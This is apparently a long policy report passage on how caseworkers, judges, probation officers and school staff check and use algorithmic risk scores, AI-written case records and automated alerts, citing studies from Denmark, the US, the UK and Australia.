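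Researchers in Denmark developed a tool named Decision Support to help caseworkers assess reports about children. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara audited it in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024) and found inconsistent scores, discrimination by age and information leakage. Leakage means that a model was developed using information it should not have had, which makes it look more accurate in testing than it will be in use. A caseworker might notice that a teenager's score looks odd beside a toddler's, but she could not detect leakage from individual cases, however many she reviewed. Her review therefore could not replace an audit carried out before she received the tool. The auditors advised against using such algorithms in child protection at all.

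In 2015 New Zealand's minister for social development, Anne Tolley, halted a proposed study that would have scored newborn babies and then checked over the following years whether the predictions came true. She objected to treating children as laboratory animals. The design had a statistical advantage, because investigations could not alter the outcomes being predicted. But officials would have held a list of babies the model rated as in danger and waited to see what happened to them. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, a team considered every referral in both groups and could investigate any of them.

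### The American government's case for expansion

The US Administration for Children and Families (ACF) now wants whole states to adopt these tools. Its brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) argues that automated risk models are more accurate and consistent than the forms most agencies fill in by hand, and take far less work. It cites randomised trials and other studies as showing "potential" to improve safety, save time, reduce disparities and make decisions easier to scrutinise. In May, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots, and it has since chosen ten jurisdictions. Oklahoma will receive $600,000 over three years, according to Tulsa Today's *OKDHS Secures $600K Federal Grant* (2026).

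It is fair to say that the tools have the "potential" to make children safer. The Colorado trial supports this, though the interval around its estimate almost reaches zero, and the evaluation of Rapid Safety Feedback shows that not every product has this benefit. Supporters of the tools sometimes make stronger claims. The think tank FREOPP credits Allegheny's tool with a 23% reduction in deaths and near-deaths, but it doesn't name the study behind the figure, and none of the Allegheny research described here measured deaths. FREOPP also mentions a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, that reduced repeat referrals, but the results are unpublished.

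The claim about disparities has reasonable support from Allegheny and much less from Colorado. The evidence that scores save time is weak. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in the length of discussions, and the fall in Douglas County was small. A state that replaced a long paper form with an automatic score could save more time, but neither trial tested that.

In its announcement, ACF also predicts that the tools can reduce unnecessary entries into foster care by steering low-risk families away from the system. Removals did not fall in the Colorado trial, but it was too small to rule out a modest change in either direction. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports that, according to an internal ACF document, the tools' benefits outweigh their risks, but they cannot replace a strong workforce.

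The Colorado result came from teams who had the original records in front of them, had to reach agreement and were free to ignore the score. A state that gives the same score to a lone screener with a long queue would be testing a different use of it. Some of the pilots differ even more from what the trials studied. Indiana is using its grant to build an algorithm that matches foster children with families, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). The trials of hotline screening provide almost no evidence about whether that will work.

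The pilots could supply the missing evidence if states introduced the tools at random and linked their records to hospital data. Fox-Sowell, a reporter for StateScoop, writes that ACF plans to track the pilots alongside data from its foster home initiative, "A Home for Every Child". A count of foster homes would not show whether a child was harmed after a screener closed her referral. ACF already offers to pay half of certain costs for any state that wants to start now, so states need not wait for the pilots' results.

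## What happens when AI writes the case record?

Allegheny's screeners could make up for some wrong scores because they could check the family's file, which was accurate. In many British councils, AI tools now write parts of children's files. If a tool puts a mistake into a child's record, the next worker who checks a score or an alert against that record will be relying on wrong information.

### From a home visit to a draft assessment

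A social worker using a note-taking tool at Leah's home puts her phone on the table, asks for consent and presses record. Speech recognition software transcribes the conversation. An LLM then condenses the transcript and sorts it under the headings of a template, as Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) describe in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. The template might be for a case note, a list of actions or a full assessment. The worker edits the draft and pastes it into the council's case system.

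Errors can enter at each step. Suppose Leah's mother says, "I'm not coping with mornings," and the software transcribes "not" as "now", so the transcript records that she is coping. She adds that her boyfriend has "moved out, I think", and the summary records this as fact. The LLM may also insert a sentence that often appears in assessments, such as "there was food in the kitchen", although nobody mentioned the kitchen. Developers call this a hallucination. The mother's remark that Leah "goes quiet when he's around" may become "Leah presents as withdrawn", which sounds like a professional's finding and no longer mentions the boyfriend.

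Some families are more exposed to these errors than others. Ada Lovelace Institute researcher Oliver Bruff said in a February 2026 CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that transcription can work less well for people with certain accents, a speech impediment or English as a second language.

Even a perfect transcript leaves out what nobody said aloud. In *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla*, Verkkouutiset reports the Finnish lecturer Katri Ylönen's point that the tool can capture a worker's observations only if she voices them during the meeting. Leah glances at her mother before every answer, but a social worker can hardly say so in front of the mother. Ylönen adds that many interpretations take shape only after the meeting.

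### Why a draft is hard to check

A risk score is a single claim that a screener can compare with her own view of the case, whereas a two-page AI draft might contain a hundred claims, nearly all of them right. Omissions are harder for the worker to notice than false sentences, because she has to remember what is missing without a prompt, perhaps after three more visits. For example, if a child said that she sleeps in her coat and the draft leaves this out, nothing in the text will look wrong.

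A draft can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. If it opens with the mother's shift pattern and the trouble with the school bus, the worker is editing an account of an overstretched parent, when she might have begun with the bruise if she had written it herself. The anchoring experiments suggest that this opening would influence her, though they used numbers rather than case notes. Training may not protect her, since the doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output and still did worse with faulty ChatGPT advice.

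A social worker is unlikely to have time to check an AI-written record against the full transcript. At 150 words a minute, an hour's conversation produces a transcript of about 9,000 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes about 38 minutes, which may be most of the time the AI tool saved. In two minutes she can read about 480 words, enough for a short summary but none of the transcript. In a check that quick, she can catch only errors that look odd or contradict something she happens to remember.

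### What social workers found in their drafts

The most detailed British study of these tools is *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies how AI affects society. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with people's legal rights in social care, the researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025 and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools with adults or children. The others were senior managers and experts from industry and universities.

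The most serious error Bruff described was a record stating that someone had shown signs of suicidal thinking, when the conversation had not touched on suicide. The social worker caught it before the record reached the council's system. Other social workers found wrong names, or details about pets and the weather in a document that should have been about a child's distress at her parents' arguments. One called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

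Interviewees checked their drafts in very different ways. Some read line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the system. The councils had made social workers responsible for the check, but there was little agreement about what it should involve. Some authorities banned the tools for statutory work, such as formal assessments, while others allowed them. Some police forces refused to have them in joint meetings.

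No interviewee reported leaving an AI error in their own records, although several had seen what looked like such errors in colleagues' records. People who volunteer for an interview may well be more careful than their colleagues. But workers know only about the errors they have caught, so those who had missed some would give the same answer. The interviews show that serious errors occur, but not how many remain after workers check the records.

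To count those, a researcher would have to compare signed records with the original recordings, then do the same for notes workers had written by hand. The second comparison matters because people mishear and forget things too. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the study, Imogen Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, writes that the tools may produce records as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better, if used responsibly. She also warns that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to spot than a plain falsehood. A worker reading one family's draft cannot see such a bias, because it appears only when someone compares many summaries.

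Few councils have made comparisons of this kind. CASCAIDr's summary describes evaluations that mostly measure hours saved and assessments completed. Experience in medicine is a reason for caution about relying on such evidence. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a law firm's article, reports that Ontario's auditor general found invented and incomplete content in notes from AI systems that the province's procurement agency had approved for doctors. Officials replied that doctors must review every note and that they had received no reports of harm to patients. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a patient whose notes omit a symptom may never learn of the omission.

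The public seems to care a great deal about whether a social worker checks an AI summary. Meers and colleagues randomly gave English carers one of three descriptions of a social care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. In the third, the social worker used the same tool, but the description did not mention a check. Jed Meers told the CELCIS webinar that ratings fell sharply on almost every measure in the third group. The checked AI summary scored higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for providing enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the individual as a person. The carers were judging an imaginary case, and they were told only that a social worker had checked the summary, not how thoroughly.

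### The doll in the court report

The best-documented failure comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where a child protection worker used ChatGPT in 2023 to help write a report for the Children's Court. The court was considering the future of a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, published its findings in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

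The report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. Later, it listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents supported the child's development. Anyone who compared the two passages could have seen the contradiction, but the worker, who claimed to check and modify ChatGPT's output, did not remove it. The team manager reviewed and signed off the report, which went to the court.

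About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the strange language and the weak risk assessment, and suspected ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The error did not change what the court or the department decided about the child.

The regulator concluded that ChatGPT had failed to understand the context. That is likely, but nobody could see what the worker had typed. If the worker mentioned the toys but left out what the father had done with the doll, ChatGPT might reasonably have listed the toys among the parents' strengths, and the prompt would be partly at fault. In either case, two people who had the full facts approved a passage that presented evidence of danger as evidence of good care.

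The worker said that ChatGPT saved time and made the work look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. Colleagues had known about the worker's use of it for at least three or four months. When senior staff reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year, they found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. The signs included American spellings and praise for a parent's "unwavering dedication". One document described a squalid home with pizza boxes, musty air and mildew creeping up the bathroom walls, and a reader could not tell which of those details a worker had seen.

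The figure of 100 could be too high or too low. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from a poor practitioner, and they would have missed any AI text that read like ordinary casework. They judged that none of the other documents affected the assessment of risk as badly as the court report had. The regulator agreed after seeing nine examples supplied by the department.

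In September 2024 the regulator ordered the department to forbid child protection staff to use such tools and to block 15 of them until 5 November 2026. The department also had to prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. It accepted that it had broken privacy rules but called the case an isolated incident. It had little basis for that claim, because its logs showed that nearly 900 employees, about 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in six months, and only ten answered an email asking what they used it for.

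English councils have taken the opposite approach, and nearly all the children's services that use AI have Copilot. They can fairly point out that an approved tool working from a recording is safer than a public chatbot working from what a tired worker types in. Models have also improved a lot since 2023, and a current one would be less likely to praise the doll if it were given the facts. But it would also write more naturally, and awkward prose was one of the things that alerted the lawyer.

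Stephen Morgan, who runs social work at the Scottish council of Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that the council's line managers check that records are personal to the child and do not look as though AI produced them. Checking that a record is personal to the child is useful. Removing the signs of AI makes the record more pleasant to read, but it also makes it harder for a lawyer or judge to know which sentences need a closer look. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is already damaging the integrity of written documents, with "significant risks" for family courts.

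### Summaries for people who were not there

A social worker can at least compare a draft with her memory of the visit. Later readers, such as the caseworkers at the UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) who decide whom to bar from working with children, have only the documents. *DBS barring referral guidance* explains that employers should refer anyone they believe has caused harm or may do so, and that a barred person who seeks work with children commits an offence.

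Caseworkers now receive each referral with an AI summary on top, according to *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026). The newsletter article is based on a transparency record that the government published in October. The AI system uses three models and handles 1,200 cases a month. Illingworth found no published figure for its accuracy.

That gap matters at this scale because if one summary in 100 contained an error serious enough to affect a decision, there would be 144 such summaries a year. A summary that leaves out an earlier complaint could help a dangerous adult keep a job in a nursery, and one that states an allegation as fact could end an innocent teacher's career. The caseworker can catch both errors by reading the underlying evidence. Whether she does so before forming an opinion depends on her workload and on whether she treats the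 summary as a guide to the evidence or a replacement for it.

A summary would help most with long files, but one study suggests that these are also harder for a model. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They had an LLM summarise each of 6,031 case notes from 100 families and then label whether the note showed work towards an activity in the family's plan, such as attending mediation. One researcher labelled all the notes by hand, consulting two colleagues from the agency about the unclear ones.

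The study measured agreement between the model and the researcher with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Length of case | Kappa | Irrelevant notes the model labelled relevant | Relevant notes the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
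| 5 to 145 days | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146 to 232 days | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233 to 387 days | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388 to 840 days | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did worse on long cases than on short ones, though it did not do worst on the very longest. Its main error was to report work on the plan when there was none. If a family's plan called for a safety plan, the model tended to count any note about safety as work on that goal. In long cases, new problems such as a parent's arrest or drug use often took priority over the original goals. A manager who relied on the model's labels could believe that a family was working through its plan when the plan no longer suited the family's situation.

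The 25 longest cases averaged 124 notes and about 30,000 words, which would take roughly two hours to read. A worker who inherits such a case has good reason to want a summary, but is unlikely to be able to check it against all the notes.

Moon and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a small model that could run on local computers and is far behind current ones. They also removed names from the notes, so the model often could not tell which parent had done what. A newer model with the full text would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But some of the disagreements had nothing to do with the model's ability. In one case, a caseworker had reluctantly started mediating between separated parents, although the plan was for the agency to connect them with a professional mediator. Moon's colleagues at the agency saw arguments for and against counting this as work on the plan. A summary that reported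 only "mediation under way" would leave out a question that the worker and her manager needed to discuss.

The study shows how a summary might go wrong in a long case, but not how often a caseworker would notice. It did not test whether the tool would mislead caseworkers, and it did not use the model to draft records.

### Time saved and thinking lost

The main argument for these tools is that they save time. Parker reports that social workers spend only around 20% of their week face to face with the people they support. In the Ada Lovelace interviews, some said they had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some were working normal hours for the first time in years. One used the time saved to message children about things like their day at school, beyond the contact the law required.

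Dumfries and Galloway's figures are more specific. Morgan said that a pilot of Magic Notes saved staff up to nine hours a week on average, according to their own reports and the council's data. The pilot was in an adult protection team, and he mentioned no comparison group. The council has since trained 1,100 staff and has about 300 regular users. Staff who found the tool unhelpful have presumably stopped using it, so asking current users how much time they save would exaggerate the benefit. Morgan plans to repeat an earlier study of how staff spend their week, which would provide better evidence.

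The largest figure comes from the probation service in England and Wales. The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* (2026) repeats a government estimate that a similar tool will save 450,000 hours a year. The organisations that developed the tool made this forecast, and it concerns people on probation, not children in need of protection.

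The saved hours don't necessarily go to families either. Morgan promised not to use them to increase caseloads but said some other areas had done so, which would leave workers there less time to check each draft.

The Department for Education, which is responsible for children's social care in England, has treated AI-written records as a workload issue. Rothera (2025) wrote *Reducing unnecessary social worker workload through the use of AI* for a group that the department set up to find ways of cutting unnecessary work. Typing up who attended a meeting is a fair example of such work, but to describe Leah's bruise, the worker has to choose between "her mother's explanation fits the injury" and "her mother gave an explanation". While choosing, she may realise that she never asked Leah herself, but a finished draft lets her skip the choice.

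Workers who edit drafts may plausibly understand families less well than those who write their own notes, but none of the studies described here tested this. The tool might even improve their understanding. A worker who types up three visits at ten at night may not be thinking hard about any of them, and one who doesn't have to take notes can watch the child's face. Morgan's staff said they felt more present in conversations, and so did many of the Ada Lovelace interviewees.

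According to CASCAIDr's summary, some social workers let the tool record the meeting and then write the report themselves. This saves less time than having the tool write it, but the worker still has to decide what the visit meant, and she can search the transcript when she is unsure of someone's words. If Leah's social worker did this, she would have to write the sentence about the bruise herself, and she could check whether the mother said "not" or "now".

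## How do youth justice decision makers use risk scores?

Risk scores in child protection are meant to estimate how much danger a child is in, which is what the worker wants to know. A judge sentencing a young person has to consider how much punishment the person deserves as well as the risk of reoffending. Young people reoffend more often than older people, so youth raises a risk score. But they are also more impulsive and more easily led by friends, which courts often treat as a reason for leniency.

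### Age in the score and age in the sentence

From 2002 to 2013, Virginia courts used a points form for adults convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. It added 13 points for being under 30, but only nine for having been locked up five or more times. Suppose two men commit the same theft, and each has 25 points before age is counted. Sam is 20, so his total rises to 38, while Carl is 50 and stays at 25. If the form recommends an alternative to jail for anyone below 35 (an invented cut-off), only Carl qualifies. A judge thinking about blame might prefer to spare Sam jail, because Sam stole on a dare and Carl has had 30 more years to learn better.

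A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may not realise that a young defendant's age put him in that group. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, warn that the label also suggests bad character, so she may blame him more for something he can't help. Even an accurate score could mislead her in this way.

One study examined COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, using the scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in scores for violent reoffending, while criminal history and the current charge together explained about 20%. Age explained 27% of the variation in scores for general reoffending. Some of this may reflect things that go with age, such as unemployment, which the data did not include, but young defendants still get higher scores.

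### What judges did in Virginia

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on how judges respond to such scores. Virginia wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter of its nonviolent offenders by giving them probation or, in more serious cases, a shorter jail term. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the risk assessment form. If the defendant scored below the cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended "alternative punishment". Judges could ignore the recommendation. Most cases ended in guilty pleas, so the results also reflect what prosecutors were willing to offer.

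In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above the cut-off with those just below it, who were mostly alike apart from the recommendation. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but when the form recommended diversion, they followed it only 44% of the time. One judge, asked about the scores, replied, "I also don't go to psychics". The recommendation's influence also faded, with judges diverting 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35% to 40% by 2017.

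To find the net effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes among eligible defendants with changes among defendants whom the form did not cover. In their 2023 online appendix, they estimate the effect at +1.0 percentage point for incarceration and +0.8 points for new felony convictions within three years. Their standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of −0.7 to 2.7 and −0.2 to 1.8, respectively. The form therefore achieved neither of its aims. Judges became more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, so total incarceration stayed about the same.

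This may be partly because the form predicted reoffending poorly. Its AUC was 0.579, little better than guessing, compared with about 0.74 for Allegheny's tool. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more data and reached only 0.591. It is hard to predict which defendants convicted of similar minor crimes will reoffend, so judges might not have prevented much crime even if they had followed the form.

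Judges were consistently more lenient with young defendants than the form recommended. At the same score, they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one, and gave the younger group sentences about 23% shorter. Even so, introducing the form in Virginia raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where every judge followed the form, the relative rise was 15 points. Later simulations, which used different definitions of following the form, gave rises of 8 to 16 points.

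These figures show a widening gap between young and older defendants. Incarceration fell overall in three of the four later simulations, so young people could have fared worse relative to older defendants without more of them going to jail. *Young and Dangerous*, a law review article, cites the Virginia research to claim that risk tools give young offenders longer sentences than older offenders for the same conduct. This claim goes further than the finding, because judges who had the form still treated young offenders more leniently.

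Nearly all these defendants were young adults in adult felony courts, so the study is only indirect evidence about how a youth court would treat a 14-year-old.

### Mistakes or mercy

A judge who diverts Sam despite his score may wrongly believe that he is unlikely to reoffend, or she may accept the prediction but think that a 20-year-old deserves another chance. Stevenson and Doleac tried to distinguish these explanations by building a second risk score from fuller criminal records. If judges were noticing signs of higher or lower risk that the original form had missed, the second score should have helped to explain when they departed from the first, but it did not. Judges were more likely to divert defendants who were young, female or unemployed, which looks more like mercy than prediction. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws on the study to argue that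 predicting a single outcome cannot account for the several aims of sentencing.

That reading is persuasive for age, because leniency towards the young is an old and openly defended practice. Every American state has a separate court system for juveniles. But the second score used only records, so it could not reflect what a judge learned in the courtroom, such as that Sam had just found a job. Some judges may also have underestimated how often 20-year-olds reoffend. A researcher could test this by telling judges each age group's reoffending rate and seeing whether they became less lenient.

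Judges' other departures from the form are harder to defend. Black defendants received sentences 12% to 15% longer than other defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under Virginia's guidelines. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, suggests that this may reflect bias against another racial group, which would resemble the selective adherence in the Dutch experiments. In Allegheny, workers' discretion narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced, but Virginia's results are a reason not to assume that this will happen elsewhere.

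Virginia's separate form for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, and only for people with higher scores. Yet after its introduction, incarceration of people convicted of rape fell by about 5 percentage points, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them some protection from blame if they were lenient and the person reoffended. Fear of blame could therefore lead judges to follow low scores as well as high ones.

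### Overrides in juvenile justice

There is little direct evidence about children, and much of it concerns the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI), a structured assessment for offenders aged 12 to 18 that services use in Canada, the United States, Singapore and the UK. A worker rates factors such as the child's criminal history, family, friends and attitudes. The ratings add up to a risk level, which the worker can override in exceptional cases.

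Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, studied 597 young people in one part of Québec and found that workers had overridden the risk level for 32.5% of them. They raised it in 30.3% of cases and lowered it in about 2%. These overrides did not improve the prediction of reoffending.

*Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (Schmidt, Killen and colleagues, 2024) found a lower rate, with probation officers overriding the risk level for 10.8% of 1,259 young people. Officers did this more often for younger children with a sexual or violent offence, and for those near the top of the moderate band. Among the young people whose level was changed, prediction was no better than chance. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) likewise found that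 in Ohio the original risk levels predicted reoffending better than the levels as adjusted by professionals.

These results look more like algorithm aversion than automation bias, but they may make the workers' judgment look worse than it was. As with investigations in child protection, closer supervision may prevent the offence a worker feared, so that her override looks like a mistake. Overriding this form also differs from rejecting a computer's score, because the worker is disagreeing with the total of ratings she supplied herself.

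The overrides tended to raise the risk level, whereas judges in Virginia used their discretion to help young people. Workers who set supervision levels may see a higher level as extra help, or fear blame if they set it too low. The pattern isn't limited to children, since Flores found that nearly all overrides for people under federal supervision in the United States also raised the risk level.

Some overrides have little to do with risk. Voices for Children, an American advocacy group, describes a screening tool that helps officers decide whether to detain a young person before court. Officers departed from it so often that researchers could not formally validate it. When officers overrode the tool to detain a child, the most common recorded reason was "other" (65.8%), which usually meant that they worried the child would run away. In another 11.7% of these cases, a parent was unwilling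 to take the child home. The officer may then agree with the low score but detain the child for lack of anywhere else to sleep, a problem that a more accurate tool would not solve.

Many officers value this discretion. According to Palo Alto University's *YLS/CMI and SAVRY Helpful for Juvenile Probation Officers Case Planning Decisions*, 33 of 43 juvenile probation officers who used SAVRY, another structured assessment, preferred an approach based on professional judgement to one based on scores. But none of these studies shows how often workers accept a wrong risk level for a child. Researchers can count overrides, but there is no override to count when a worker signs off a mistaken assessment without thinking.

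### Prediction before an offence

The British government is considering using data earlier, before children come to the attention of the justice system. In early 2026 it set up an advisory panel of academics, practitioners and technologists, chaired by the justice minister Jake Richards. The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) says the natural first step is to help youth justice workers, social workers, teachers and police share data, which could later make machine learning possible.

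The ministry supports its case for early help by citing the figure that 80% of prolific adult offenders received their first caution or conviction as children. This figure does not show that most children who receive a caution become prolific offenders. Suppose 1,000 children in an area receive a caution or conviction, and the area later has 50 prolific adult offenders, 40 of whom were among those children. The 80% figure would be correct, but a system that predicted prolific offending for all 1,000 children would be wrong about 960 of them.

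At the panel's first meeting, in June, one member pointed out that children change especially quickly between 11 and 15, so a pattern in a child's earlier records may not continue. Members also worried that calling unmet needs "risk factors" could help criminalise children, and that a model might identify concerns that no service had the capacity to address. They wanted children and families to understand the results, and suggested trying simple methods before complex ones. The ministry promised the panel an update in the autumn.

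As with the home-visiting programmes in child welfare, the case for early help is strongest when a flag leads to something a family would want anyway, such as speech therapy or a mentor. Fair Trials, which campaigns for the rights of people accused of crimes, argues that governments should ban systems that profile people and predict offending, because police and court records carry past discrimination into the predictions and because treating someone as a future offender undermines the presumption of innocence. European Union law already bans some predictions of this kind.

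Much of this disagreement depends on who can see the flag. If only a school counsellor sees it and the family can refuse help, it is hard to call the system a form of policing. If police can see it too, they may watch the child more closely, record more minor offences and so make the prediction look correct. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the Probation Inspectorate, describes this feedback loop and warns that agencies may reuse data for purposes such as immigration enforcement (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026). A promise to use a flag only for support would therefore be credible only with technical and legal limits on access.

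McClory-Tiarks and colleagues write mainly about adults, but suggest that readers consider the same risks in youth justice. They expect heavy workloads to increase automation bias, and think practitioners may be reluctant to depart from a score in high-risk cases for fear of damaging their own reputations. This is a reasonable concern after Allegheny, but it is based on research from elsewhere, since probation services in England and Wales make little use of AI beyond administrative tasks. They recommend a published checklist that a service must complete before adopting any AI tool, and continued review so that it can withdraw harmful tools.

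Scotland is starting with less ambitious uses. Its Children's Hearings System deals with children who need protection and children who have offended. The Scottish Children's Reporter Administration's *'A Double-edged Sword' Potential Uses of AI in the Children's Hearing System* (2026) reports on workshops about what AI should and should not do there. Human connection is the first theme in its discussion of the findings, and its first recommendation is to limit the use of AI. It also calls for thoroughly comparing costs and benefits and involving the people affected in designing any system.

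The organisation is exploring two tools, one to remove sensitive information from reports and another to help staff write witness statements. Both could lead to automation bias, even though neither predicts anything about a child. If the first tool blacks out a foster carer's address on page two but misses it on page nine, a busy worker who sees the black bars may assume the tool has removed every mention and send the address to a violent parent.

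Witness statements carry a different risk, because a court may need to know which words came from the witness. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe how Hertfordshire police tested LLMs for drafting statements. The LLMs saved time for the officers taking the statements but created more work for the disclosure officer and prosecutors, who had to disclose every version.

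## Who checks the automated alerts and estimates used by schools and border officials?

Schools have only minutes to check a weapon alert, whereas a judge can take days to consider a risk score. On 20 October 2025, safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, rejected a false alert within two minutes, but armed police still came to the school.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches images from thousands of school cameras for guns. One evening, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice when the software flagged his bag of Doritos as a possible gun. The alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*).

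The Baltimore Banner reports that Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes what happened next. The alert went out at 7.04 pm. By 7.06, two of the district's safety managers and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7.23.

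Principals receive these alerts only for information, and the district expects them to raise any concern with its safety office. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message. According to The Baltimore Banner, she told investigators that she had tried to reach safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. The students' lawyer, however, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that she overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on this yet.

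CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the alert was cancelled after the police search. The official timeline shows it was cancelled 17 minutes before police arrived, and Omnilert also says staff cancelled it within about two minutes.

If the Inspector General is right, the principal made a commission error when she already had evidence against the alert on her phone. She had also studied the picture and still thought the alert worth reporting, although the safety staff had seen no threat in it. The police may have made a similar error. The students' lawyers say that the officers also had the picture and didn't look at it properly before drawing their guns. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, one of the lawyers tells Kelleher that the case is about how people "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". But the officers were responding to a report from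 the principal and a colleague of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which was based on a software alert that three people had already rejected.

According to the lawsuit, officers handcuffed and searched all four boys. Allen went into therapy, and his grandfather says Allen avoids the benches where he was sitting.

False alerts are common. The Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the system had sent since 2023 required staff to call the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* gives this as a 99% false positive rate, but an alert about a realistic toy gun might not require a call to the police either. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false positives a day. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system also failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly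 shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025.

At Kenwood, 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director explained that "principals are not security experts", according to a news report on the website of the police union FOP Lodge 4. He also said the district had had no false positives. Given Baltimore County's record, this may mean only that the security team stopped any false alerts before they went any further, which is still what schools need.

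### Software that reads pupils' messages

Companies such as Gaggle and Securly scan what pupils type on school accounts and devices, and alert staff to signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Ten reported using AI to flag activity, but only six reported having a team to review the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock. The first person to judge an alert may therefore be a school counsellor at home in the evening.

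Brittani Phillips, a counsellor in Florida, received a "severe" alert about an eighth-grade boy at about 7 pm from a platform where pupils talk about their problems with a chatbot. In EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026), she describes spending the evening on the phone with his mother, trying to find out how vulnerable he was. She also called the police. The boy is now in ninth grade and makes a point of greeting her in the hall. Nobody can know what he would have done without the alert, but Phillips could check it with someone who knew him instead of simply accepting or dismissing it.

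Other pupils have fared much worse. After Gaggle flagged one girl's joke, a court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days, according to WUSF (2025). Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged about 500 pupils over four years, and at least 72 of them were arrested or hospitalised against their will, according to a second-hand report in Futurism. Some of those pupils may have been in real danger, so the 72 cases were not necessarily all errors. Futurism adds that laws in states such as Florida and Tennessee require schools to tell the police about any hint of violence. A teacher who can see that a message is a joke may therefore be unable to stop what follows.

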